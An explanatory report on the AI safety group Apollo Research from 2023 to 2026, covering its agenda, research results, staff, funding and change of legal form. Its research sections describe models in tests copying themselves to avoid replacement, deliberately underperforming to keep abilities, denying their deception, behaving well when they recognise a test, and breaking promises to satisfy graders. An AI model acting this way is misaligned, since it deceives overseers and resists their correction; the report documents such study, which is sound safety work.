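# Apollo Research from 2023 to 2026: Its Agenda, Organization and Funding

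## What did Apollo Research plan to do when it was founded in 2023?

Apollo Research is an AI safety organization in London that tests advanced AI models for signs that they are covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It also studies where such behavior comes from. Marius Hobbhahn and a small group of fellow researchers launched it in May 2023 as a project under an established charity. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a company (Apollo Research, 2026).

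Apollo Research (2023) published a short version of its plan on its website on 29 May. The next day, *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller version on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post their work ("beren" is the username of Beren Millidge, a co-founder). Most of the public record of the plan comes from these two texts and from posts and a funding application that Apollo wrote later in 2023, so it is largely Apollo's account of itself. The rest is a grant page, remarks from donors and readers, and Millidge's CV.

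### The problem Apollo set out to detect

Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment*, published in September 2023, describes deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned model appears aligned in order to pursue its own goals. In one example, a company trains a personal assistant to be helpful and honest, but the assistant also acquires an unintended goal of accumulating resources. It seems helpful and honest whenever the company tests it. It helps users when they need help, but steals from them when they aren't paying attention and hides the thefts from the company.

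"Aligned" here means that a model's goals match those its designers intended or endorsed. The deception has to be strategic, which Apollo Research defined as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A deceptively aligned model behaves well where it expects oversight and badly where it does not. The definition excludes a model whose designers tell it to lie to users, because that model is doing what they want. It also excludes a model that stops deceiving as soon as it is instructed to be honest, which shows deceptive behavior but not as a stable property. Since 2024 Apollo has mainly called its subject "scheming", which means an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend.

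There are two broad ways to catch the thieving assistant. A behavioral evaluation judges a model by what it says and does in a constructed situation. For example, testers might set up a honeypot, a kind of bait, by giving the assistant access to a bank account that seems unguarded and seeing whether it takes money. But an assistant that can recognize the bait will leave the money alone. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations, so here researchers would look for the hidden goal itself. They would need white-box access, which means access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes as it runs). A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs.

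### The argument of the announcement

Hobbhahn and colleagues claimed that deception is "a crucial step in many major catastrophic AI risk scenarios" and that detecting it is an early step toward many possible solutions. With a reliable detector, researchers could see whether a new training method had made a model more honest or only better at appearing honest. Lawmakers could examine a concrete failure, and a company would have evidence about the model it was about to release. In its funding application that summer, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo Research added that deceptive alignment had received little empirical study until very recently.

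The founders called detection the "most important and tractable step" toward addressing the problem. A reader, M. Y. Zuo, asked why, and nobody from Apollo replied in the thread. The case for importance is fairly strong, because a fault that conceals itself can also defeat the checks developers use to find other faults. The case for tractability was much weaker in May 2023. Apollo could point to promising early experiments but offered no comparison with other lines of safety work.

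The founders ultimately wanted a single suite of tests combining behavioral evaluations, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and interpretability. They split the work in two because they thought interpretability was not yet ready for state-of-the-art models. Waiting for it to improve would have left those models untested.

The interpretability arm had two research bets. One was a new "unsupervised" approach, which looks for structure in a network without people labeling it first. In a hiring post that summer, Apollo Research declined to describe the approach publicly, citing the risk of misuse. The other bet continued existing work on superposition, the tendency of neural networks to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Three of the starting team, Millidge, Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, had written a 2022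 post on separating such features, according to Millidge's CV. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that it was too early to tell whether either technique would scale to larger models, and that they meant to "fail fast" and then either invest more in a technique or drop it. They also wanted to benchmark interpretability tools, for example by checking whether a tool could find a backdoor that someone had planted in a network.

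The behavioral arm would divide deception into parts and measure each one. The founders compared this to establishing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. A model might have goals, the ability to reason about means to an end, and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and its circumstances), and still fail to combine them to deceive. Safety was another reason for the method, since testing the parts separately is less dangerous than building a fully deceptive model to see what it does. Apollo Research planned to track how the parts developed as models became more capable. Its testers would use plain prompts, software that lets a model act as an agent, and fine-tuning.

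The reason for merging the arms was that Hobbhahn and colleagues expected that sufficiently capable models "will be able to fool all behavioral evaluations", so auditors would need some white-box access. This follows from the definition of deceptive alignment. If a model behaves well whenever it believes someone is watching, and is good enough at telling when that is, no amount of good behavior in tests can distinguish it from an honest model. In September, Apollo Research also concluded that auditors should examine a model's training data, training procedure and earlier saved versions as well as the finished product.

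Three of Apollo's researchers, Jérémy Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Sharkey, endorsed the same view in January 2024 in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which they co-wrote with Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). In an April post of the same title about the paper (Apollo Research, 2024), the organization still called interpretability-based evaluation "a core part" of its vision. The prediction is hard to test because the founders never defined "sufficiently capable" and gave no date.

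White-box access also depends on the companies that own the models, which guard their weights closely. Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hobbhahn and whose earlier work on deceptive alignment Apollo had adapted, was enthusiastic when he donated to Apollo Research. But he was concerned that a small lab might struggle to get access to the best models, which would slow its agenda substantially. Apollo Research (2023) listed some ways around this problem in a July 2023 security policy. Its staff could work in sealed rooms on a company's premises, on machines with no network connection. Cryptographic methods could let the two sides run a test without the company revealing its weights or Apollo revealing the test. Alternatively, the company could run Apollo's tests itself, under some form of outside check.

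### The order of the research

Lukas Finnveden, another reader of the announcement, asked whether Apollo planned to test if models can deceive or if they are inclined to. Finnveden pointed out that testing inclination also requires testing ability, since a model that never deceives may be unable to. Hobbhahn replied that Apollo would do all of it, in a fixed order.

1. Test whether a model has components of deceptive ability, giving it a lot of help ("handholding") and using behavioral evaluations and fine-tuning.
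2. Test, with the same help, whether it has more general deceptive abilities.
3. Reduce the help step by step and see whether the deception still appears.
4. Study which training methods lead to more strategic deception, and whether changes to the data, the technique or the order of fine-tuning lead to less.
5. Use the results to reduce the chance that AI companies deploy deceptive models.

The third step connects whether a model can deceive to whether it is inclined to. A model that deceives only after heavy coaching has shown little more than that it can. If it keeps deceiving as the testers reduce the coaching, the behavior comes more from the model and less from the testers. The five steps don't include interpretability, which was half of the announced agenda. That may mean little, since Hobbhahn was answering a question about evaluations, but the list matches Apollo's later work more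 closely than the two-part plan described above.

The fifth step depends on other people acting on what Apollo finds. Hobbhahn and colleagues hoped to audit models for the companies directly and to advise on legislation. They also hoped that demonstrating dangerous abilities in controlled settings would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that their models were safe, as drug and aircraft makers do. They did not claim that any of this would solve alignment. Good tests would turn a "one-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one, because developers who catch a misaligned model before release can fix it and try again. Without tests, their first attempt has to succeed.

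A commenter named Akash asked what happens after a test for a dangerous ability comes back positive, and Sharkey agreed that the question was neglected. Apollo partly answered it in November 2023, arguing in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. It also conceded that audits can create false confidence, that developers can end up optimizing for the audit, and that behavioral tests cannot guarantee safety.

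### The team, and the comparison with ARC Evals

The announcement listed eight starting members. Hobbhahn was director and chief executive, Sharkey led research and strategy, Chris Akin was chief operating officer, and Braun was lead engineer. Lucius Bushnaq, Mikita Balesni and Scheurer were research scientists, with Scheurer due to join a few months later. By the time of the summer hiring post, Balesni and Scheurer were leading the evaluations work with guidance from Hobbhahn, and Bushnaq and Braun were leading the interpretability work with guidance from Sharkey. Apollo Research hoped to make two to four offers for the evaluations team and one to three for the interpretability team.

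The eighth member was Millidge, who left almost immediately. According to the team list in the announcement, Millidge left "on good terms to pursue a different opportunity". That opportunity was Zyphra, an AI company in Palo Alto that Millidge co-founded in July 2023. Millidge describes being one of Apollo's four co-founders from May to July 2023 and helping with early fundraising, setup, direction and hiring.

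When Apollo was founded, ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, was already testing models for dangerous abilities. (The team became an independent nonprofit called METR in December 2023.) Hobbhahn and colleagues called Apollo's approach "narrow and deep" and ARC's "broad and less deep". ARC Evals looked at a wide range of abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself or acquire resources, while Apollo planned to start with deception and its prerequisites. As far as the founders knew, ARC Evals relied mostly on behavioral tools and meant to add others later. Apollo planned to use fine-tuning and interpretability from the start and to do its own basic interpretability research. The founders added that a second team would be worth having even if it did the same work, because two groups working separately are less likely to miss the same thing.

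### Money and legal form

Apollo began with enough money to operate but not to grow. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a funding gap of $1.4 million for the first year, and thought they could use a further $7–10 million effectively. They had raised the second figure from $4–6 million on 4 June, after revising their hiring plans. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records the largest early grant, $1,535,480 awarded in June 2023 for research "with a focus on interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive". This is outside evidence that the founders presented interpretability to funders as central to the plan.

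Apollo had no charitable status of its own and worked through a fiscal sponsor, the American research nonprofit Rethink Priorities. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives money and handles legal duties for a project without charitable status. Rethink Priorities says that the project pays a fee and shares the sponsor's tax-exempt status, the sponsor provides financial oversight and operational support, and the founders keep control of decisions.

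The founders intended to leave this arrangement after 6 to 12 months and had not decided what would replace it. One option was an ordinary nonprofit, and another was a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public benefit alongside its shareholders' interests. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, has a typical PBC law. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. If the company is not publicly traded, only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce that requirement. Directors can therefore put safety ahead of profit, but the public cannot sue to make them do so.

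Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that "in an optimal world" philanthropic or public money would pay for everything, because that would best align financial incentives with safety. They could imagine selling audits, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or interpretability tools, but they warned that trying to maximize profit from these would create "obvious perverse incentives". They didn't say what these incentives were, but the most obvious is that an auditor paid by AI companies has a reason not to upset them.

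Within weeks the plan was firmer, and Apollo Research said in its summer grant application that it would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) within a year, which it thought would let it grow faster and draw on more kinds of funding. It was also considering private investment if evaluations could make money and philanthropy fell short. Marcus Abramovitch, who recommended the grant, preferred that it become a nonprofit rather than a company selling audits.

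### Commitments that can be checked

Most of the announcement is a statement of aims, and an organization can miss an aim without breaking its word. Some of the aims are nevertheless specific enough to compare with what happened later:

- Apollo would combine behavioral and interpretability tests in one evaluation suite.
- It would audit the models of leading AI companies from outside, and work with companies and regulators on ways to give auditors secure white-box access.
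- It would demonstrate dangerous abilities only where it could do so safely, and would regularly reconsider whether such research was worth the risk.
- It would leave Rethink Priorities after 6 to 12 months, which means between late November 2023 and late May 2024.
- If it took a for-profit form, it would make sure that it had no legal obligation to maximize profit, and would choose investors who shared its safety goals.
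- It would soon release a policy on which research it publishes. The security policy of July 2023 fulfilled this one within two months.

The founders used the word "commit" only once, when they described what they would do if their own methods failed. If they audited potentially dangerous models with state-of-the-art tools they had built and found the tools "insufficient for the task", they would make the inadequacy of current evaluations widely known and argue against developing and deploying such models. The founders set no deadline and did not define what counts as insufficient, so Apollo must decide when the commitment applies.

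## Why did Apollo's research move from interpretability to evaluations, and then to the causes of scheming?

Apollo's plan in 2023 was half interpretability and half evaluations. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) had sections on scheming research, monitoring and governance, but none on interpretability, and it ranked evaluations second to research on what causes scheming. Apollo has explained at length why it put the causes of scheming ahead of evaluations. The end of its interpretability work is harder to explain, partly because people who did that work left at the same time.

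### What the interpretability team tried

One line of work built on sparse dictionary learning, a way of untangling the overlapping concepts in a network's neurons. Researchers train a small second network to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of "features", only a few of which may be active at once. Each feature then tends to match something a person can recognize. The usual training rewards accurate rebuilding, even of features that barely affect what the model does. Braun and colleagues at Apollo instead trained the features "end to end", putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and rewarding features that kept its output the same. Apollo Research (2024) described this as an improved training method in its first-year update.

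The Local Interaction Basis was more ambitious. Researchers can rewrite a network's activations in new coordinates without losing information. This method looks for coordinates that separate out whatever has no effect on the output and leave each remaining feature interacting with only a few others. Its theory starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behavior.

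The results were mostly negative, though Apollo Research thought the theory might still be useful. It had moved to large models before it was sure the method worked on toy ones. It had also tried to build a whole framework and technique from scratch in about nine months, which made the parts hard to check separately. The founders had meant to "fail fast" on bets like this one, but the project's design made it hard to tell early on that it was failing.

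For the first six months, Apollo kept its interpretability work private because it worried that publishing would speed up AI capabilities. The lack of outside feedback was a bigger drawback than it had expected, and a year later it was still unsure whether secrecy had been the right choice.

By the end of 2024 the team had doubts about sparse dictionary learning. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) pointed out that identifying features in a model's activations does not immediately reveal how its weights compute them. The team therefore began to split up the weights using parameter decomposition, which looks for a small set of simple subnetworks that together give the shortest description of how the network works. The method had produced some encouraging results, but only in toy models.

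The first write-up appeared on 25 January 2025 under the name attribution-based parameter decomposition. "Attribution" means estimating how much each subnetwork contributed to a given output. In the December update, the approach was called Sparse Parameter Decomposition, or SPD. Those initials also fit Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, a different and later method.

The project closest to Apollo's original purpose tried to detect deception by AI agents using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The project's preliminary conclusion in December 2024 was that probes could add one layer to a set of defenses but were "not reliable enough on their own". This result was useful but fell well short of the combined suite of behavioral and white-box tests that the founders had wanted.

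### The departures

The team was still ambitious despite this. In the same update, Apollo Research argued that most interpretability research followed directions similar to those of the leading AI companies. It thought an organization outside these companies should improve the methods and look for flaws in them, and wrote, "We would like to become that organization". It was looking for a large funder to support this.

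Sharkey signed that update as chief strategy officer. Sharkey and Bushnaq now work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, according to the mentor page of MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. They have continued to develop parameter decomposition there. Sharkey's forum profile also lists Goodfire, but not the date of the move. Heimersheim, another member of the interpretability team, had moved to FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, by about autumn 2025. This date is inferred from Heimersheim's profile, which lists the January 2025 post on parameter decomposition as nine months old.

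These profiles list the researchers' new employers but not their reasons for leaving. The December update suggests two pressures, although connecting them to the departures is an inference. The expansion depended on a funder Apollo had not yet found, and Apollo wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries" to keep its staff. Meanwhile, its evaluations were producing results about models that companies were preparing to release, but its newest interpretability method still worked only on toy models. The interpretability research continued outside the leading AI companies, as Apollo had hoped, but at a different organization.

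### From component skills to scheming itself

The behavioral arm began, as planned, by testing the parts of deception separately. In May 2024 it built tests of whether a model acting as an agent could reason about itself and about what other people know. In one task, the model has to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter scrambles that word in everything it writes, so the model has to notice the filter and switch it off. Apollo used these tests to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o.

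In December 2024 Apollo published a study that tested six leading models directly for scheming. Meinke (2025), an Apollo researcher, explained the design in a talk, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. To scheme, a model must have a goal, know that its developers do not share the goal and are watching, and conclude that it should therefore undermine them. The researchers supplied the goal and the knowledge in the text they gave the model, then observed whether it drew the conclusion.

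TIME's *New tests reveal AI capacity for deception* described one of the scenarios. A model learns that its goal is to advance renewable energy and that "nothing else matters". It then finds company files which reveal that its owners want to protect their existing energy business and plan to replace it. Depending on the model, it tried to copy itself to another server in between 0.3% and 10% of runs. (The files it copied were not really its weights.)

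In another scenario, models found information that scoring above 50% on a math test would lead their developers to remove their mathematical ability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when the scenario favored a high score and 34% when it favored a low one. It also underperformed when the researchers gave it no goal.

OpenAI's o1 maintained its deception most persistently. TIME reported that o1 admitted the deception only about 20% of the time when questioned afterwards, while Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in over 80% of cases. Meinke said o1 kept up the deception in over 85% of cases, slightly more than TIME's figure implies.

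Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told TIME that such results are "often wrong by 50%" but not usually by 90%. That is accurate enough to support the claim that models can scheme, which is what Apollo was testing, but much less helpful for estimating how often they would. The Oxford researcher Harry Mayne objected in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that scheming requires a model to act of its own volition. Another critic, Orallo, wanted to know how likely the behavior was, what made it more likely and what mechanism produced it.

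Apollo had proposed three arguments about scheming that a developer could use to claim a model is safe: the model cannot reason its way to scheming, it could do no serious harm if it schemed, or the developer's controls would hold even if it tried. After the study, Apollo concluded that the first, one of the easier arguments to make, no longer applied to leading models in general. It recommended that developers monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It planned to test next whether models could do serious harm by scheming, and then whether developers' controls would hold.

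The new tests were also flawed, because they could not separate a model's ability to scheme from its willingness to do so. Apollo had expected a strong nudge like "nothing else matters" to override a model's inclinations, so that the tests would measure only ability. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) reports that this did not work. If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, the first may be more capable or just more willing. Newer models schemed more on average, but results varied widely from task to task.

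This made it hard to turn results into advice. After testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying it. Apollo later wrote that it was unsure whether the advice had been too cautious, since it did not know how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards it would add. The released version schemed about as often as the early one when the researchers pushed it, but about half as often when they did not.

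Apollo then checked whether its tests of component skills had predicted scheming. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports the results of running the component tests and the scheming tests on 22 models, 100 times per test. The easy versions of the component tests were somewhat useful predictors, but the hard versions were useless or misleading because they often depended on one unusual insight. Without a hint, even very capable models often failed to check whether something was altering their own output, and scored zero. Apollo judged the component tests clearly inadequate for high-stakes decisions and recommended measuring dangerous abilities directly wherever possible.

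This counts against the founding method but doesn't refute it. Apollo's own attempt at an early warning failed, but Apollo called the analysis less rigorous than a published paper, and the scheming tests were a poor measure because they didn't separate a model's ability to scheme from its willingness to do so.

### When models recognize the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was a more serious problem. In 2025 Apollo's researchers found that newer models were checking the sizes of the files they copied. Some concluded that a file was too small to contain an AI model, so the scenario was implausible. Others noticed impossible dates. The researchers could fix such details, but Apollo expected models to recognize more of its scenarios as artificial over time.

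The problem became central in a study with OpenAI that September. The two teams tested whether training could reduce "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini written rules against scheming and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations, with more than 180 scenarios in total, that other researchers had built separately from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

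The roughly thirtyfold drop may mean that the training made the models more honest, or that it made them better at telling when to behave. The models reasoned more about being tested after the training. Covert actions became more common when researchers removed that reasoning from the chain of thought, and rarer when they added it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and the study could not determine how much. On a separate set of conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell by only about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%, though OpenAI cautioned that the two measures are not directly comparable.

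Training that does not target scheming can also produce this awareness. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, found that it grew in o3 while OpenAI was training the model's general abilities, before safety training began. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one scenario about falsifying records, reasoning about oversight or grading then fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time of release, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

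However, *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a LessWrong post, reported that models act about the same whether they believe they are in a test or in real use. That conflicts with the results on o3, so the effect may depend on the model and the scenario. But the post also found that evaluators can't safely report a single scheming rate unless a person reads the transcripts.

In February 2026 the problem led Apollo to decline to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had received an early version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time. In the statement it co-wrote for Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo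 told readers not to treat the testing as evidence "for or against" the model's alignment.

The refusal did not become a general rule. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, OpenAI released a coding model that Apollo had assessed. In May, Apollo reported on Meta's Muse Spark, even though it had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen, according to Apollo's research overview, *A Science of Scheming*. Lack of time probably contributed to the Opus refusal, along with the model's evaluation awareness.

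### The turn to causes

Apollo had announced its new direction days before it received Opus 4.6, so the refusal cannot have prompted the change. Apollo's *We Need A Science of Scheming*, published on 19 January 2026, asked which causes of scheming will fade as companies train larger models and which will get worse. Apollo was concerned that AI systems will soon do much of the research that produces their successors. A scheming system doing that research could pass on its aims without any single decision looking wrong.

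In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training strengthens those that earn a high score. The score comes from a grader, often another AI model, which can reward only what looks good. Apollo Research expected this to push models toward scheming in three ways. Long tasks often go better for a model that gathers resources or bends rules. Imperfect oversight penalizes only the misbehavior it catches, which favors misbehavior that stays hidden. Finally, a model may behave well only because it has worked out what the grader rewards, in which case training meant to teach honesty instead teaches it to satisfy the grader.

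Apollo chose to focus on the last of these, which it considered the least understood. It calls the behavior "oversight gaming" and planned to measure it, reproduce it in controlled training experiments and then look for "scaling laws", simple rules that predict how a property changes as models grow. Such laws exist for some AI abilities, but Apollo was guessing that they also exist for scheming, and it called this a bet. The curves it published to illustrate the idea came from toy mathematics.

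In the May 2026 update, Apollo Research made the order of priorities explicit. Evaluations had become the second priority because "They cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." The research would address two questions:

- Will future models have misaligned preferences by default?
- Will training against those preferences fail?

In the same update, Apollo described evaluation campaigns as central to its agenda, because researchers need to observe many models to separate general patterns from the quirks of one. "Second priority" therefore somewhat overstates the change. Apollo was also building a product for monitoring coding agents.

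Apollo had been interested in the causes of scheming since 2023, when Hobbhahn's plan included a study of which training methods lead to deception. By early 2024 Apollo was trying to show from start to finish how training could make a model deceptively aligned, but it cut the project back drastically when the work proved too large. By 2026 ordinary training was producing models that reasoned about their graders, so researchers no longer had to create them deliberately. Hobbhahn also thought that time was short, and told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the best time for a very large research program on scheming was "immediately".

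### A first result: reward-seeking

The clearest product of the new agenda so far is *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), a study by researchers at Apollo and OpenAI. It tests how far a model's behavior depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. This is hard to determine just by observing the model, because a model that seeks reward and one that aims to do the job well act identically whenever the grader rewards good work.

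The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They wrote fake news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated an invented fact as true, and trained the model on them. One copy of the model learned that graders reward one way of writing a loop in code, while the developer prefers another. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

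*Grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader rewards it and the developer opposes it, minus how often it uses that style when the developer wants it and the grader rewards the opposite.*

Using two copies rules out some simpler explanations. If researchers taught a model only that graders like a style, it might adopt the style because it assumed users liked it too, or because the documents had mentioned it. Here the model has to side with one party against the other.

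Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in its training for general abilities, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during this training. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and developers, stayed comparatively flat, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports that a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to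 78.

To check the measure, the researchers tested it on models whose leanings they already knew. An open model from OpenAI had an average gap of 33 points, and a version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading had a gap of 86. The researchers also trained three models to favor the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model favored.

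The study bears most directly on Apollo's second question. If a model behaves honestly because it believes the grader rewards honesty, further training may change only its beliefs about the grader. But reward-seeking is not the same as scheming. The measure does not distinguish a model that seeks a high score for its own sake from one that uses the score to protect a hidden goal, and only the second is deceptively aligned. The trend also comes from a single training run, without safety training, of a model that OpenAI released in 2025. It shows reward-seeking growing during one model's training, whereas a scaling law would have to predict how reward-seeking changes from one generation of models to the next.

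## Who has worked for Apollo, who has paid for it, and why did it become a company?

Most of the people behind Apollo's 2026 research joined after the launch. Of the eight founding members, only Hobbhahn, Akin and Scheurer were still on Apollo Research's team page in July 2026, and only Hobbhahn had the title of co-founder. In the three years after the launch, Apollo went from a small project funded mainly by grants to a company with investors and a product to sell.

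### Staff and offices

In May 2024, Apollo Research reported that it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. It hired five more by December, which makes 20 if nobody left. The July 2026 team page lists 36 people: 27 technical staff, four in governance, and five in management and operations. In a job advertisement from about the same time, Apollo Research said it had a team of about 35 in London and the rest of Europe.

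Some early donors had worried that Apollo would grow too fast, and Hubinger warned it not to overextend. Apollo replied that it had more experiments than people to run them, and that it could pause hiring if it had misjudged. It said speeding up would be harder, because most hiring rounds took three months. It expected to have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it could raise the money, and it only just reached 15.

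Charlotte Stix and Alexander Meinke, two of Apollo's best-known current staff, were not on the founding team. Stix was head of AI governance by December 2024 and chief governance officer by July 2026. With Sharkey gone, Stix, Hobbhahn and Akin were the only people on the team page with "chief" in their titles. Stix also led the chapter on loss of control (people losing the ability to direct or stop AI systems) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Meinke, who presented the 2024 study of scheming, is a "member of technical staff". Apollo gives that title to nearly all its researchers and engineers, so it doesn't indicate his seniority.

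The evaluations team kept most of its people while the interpretability researchers were leaving. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, a job advertisement online in October 2025, listed 11 team members. Nine of them were on the team page in July 2026. The other two were Nix Goldowsky-Dill and Balesni, one of the founding members. The page does not give reasons for their absence.

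Apollo began to build a presence in the United States at the end of 2025. In a December hiring post, Apollo Research (2025) advertised its first job in Washington, managing relations with American intelligence agencies. It was also looking for its first full-time legal employee, to cover British, American and European law. By May 2026, it had three people in a new San Francisco office and wanted more than ten there by the end of the year. It planned to open a Washington office in June, citing a large increase in interest from the US government. The July team page mentions the San Francisco office but not one in Washington.

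### Grants and reserves

Apollo's largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It gave Apollo a startup grant in June 2023 and later $2,178,700 for general support, which it said was for evaluations, interpretability and governance. *Apollo Research — General Support*, an entry in the online database Longterm Wiki, dates the second grant to May 2024.

Another early donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed three amounts from Tallinn for Apollo in the second half of 2023: $490,000 through the fund itself, $277,169 through a program called Lightspeed Grants, and $115,331 through a related body, Survival and Flourishing .Com. The fund awarded the $490,000 as an advance before the round finished. It is probably the same money as the "~$500k" that Apollo mentioned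 to other donors that summer.

Apollo also raised money on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. Hubinger gave $100,000 and Tristan Hume gave $200,000, which together made up about half of the $600,000 Apollo had asked for.

| Date | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 |
| Summer 2023 | Hubinger and Hume, through Manifund | $300,000 |
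| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through three channels | $882,500 if the amounts do not overlap |
| May 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,178,700 |
| Announced January 2026 | Investors led by 50Y | Undisclosed |
| 2026 | Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $315,000 |

These amounts are only part of Apollo's income. By May 2024, it had received money from seven philanthropic sources, had two commercial contracts, and had told Manifund donors that it could not publish a full list of funders. Its costs also suggest that it had other income. In 2023 it budgeted about $200,000 a year for each technical employee, including computing and office costs, so 20 people would cost roughly $4 million a year. The pre-2026 grants in the table total about $4.9 million, and they would have had to last two and a half years.

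Apollo aimed to keep enough money in reserve to operate for at least six months. In December 2024, it reported that its reserves had averaged nine months of operation since its previous update. Its spending was within 3% of its budget in each of the first three quarters of 2024.

Nine months is still a short time for an organization trying to hire experienced people, who may not want to leave a secure job for one that might run out of money, as Apollo had pointed out in 2023. A year later, it reported that it had lost candidates to industry because it could not make offers quickly enough, guarantee the money or match the salaries. It also said its leaders were spending far more time on fundraising than they had expected, at the expense of research. In December 2024 this was the only problem from its first-year update that it had been unable to solve. It wanted donors to commit at least $1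 million each on a recurring basis.

Apollo Research wrote in 2023 that several donors had given less, or held back, because they expected someone else to cover the gap. Marcus Abramovitch, who recommended the Manifund grant, could not understand why Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund didn't fund Apollo in full. Apollo thought it could productively spend $5–7 million in its first year and $10–20 million in its second, far more than the known grants.

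Pay was another constraint. In 2023 Apollo estimated that its salaries were between a tenth and a half of those at the leading AI companies. It cited Anthropic, which paid software engineers in London £250,000–420,000, not counting shares. Apollo's October 2025 job advertisement offered £100,000–200,000.

### From a sponsored project to a company

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its main reason was that more customers wanted its research and evaluations, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to serve them on a large scale. It also argued that safety research and tools were "drastically behind" what the risks required, and that a company could grow faster. Finally, it expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

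Trouble with fundraising probably also contributed to Apollo's decision to become a company, though the announcement did not mention it. Unlike a nonprofit, a company can sell shares to investors and offer them to employees it cannot afford to pay at market rates. Apollo has not said whether it gives employees shares.

Apollo's plans for its legal form had changed twice by then. In summer 2023, it intended to become a PBC within a year. In December 2024, it reported that a separate body, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, had gained US nonprofit status. Apollo said it would leave its fiscal sponsor the next quarter, which would give it more autonomy, lower costs and governance suited to its needs. That update did not mention a PBC.

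The next quarter ended in March 2025, but in January 2026 Apollo still described itself as "spinning off from our fiscal sponsor", this time into a company. The simplest reading is that the move to the foundation did not happen as planned, and that Apollo stayed with its sponsor until it was ready to become a company. Some of its work may also have moved to the foundation during 2025, since the announcement refers to a "non-profit entity" without naming it. There is no public explanation for the delay or for the return to the original plan. Growing demand during 2025 and the failure to find large recurring donations would together explain both, but this is an inference.

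The change may have been unfair to donors, who had paid for research that a private company would now use. Apollo said it had always told foundations that it might become a PBC, and the 2023 announcement and grant application both raised the possibility publicly. But someone who read only the December 2024 update, which asked for long-term donations, would have expected Apollo to remain a nonprofit.

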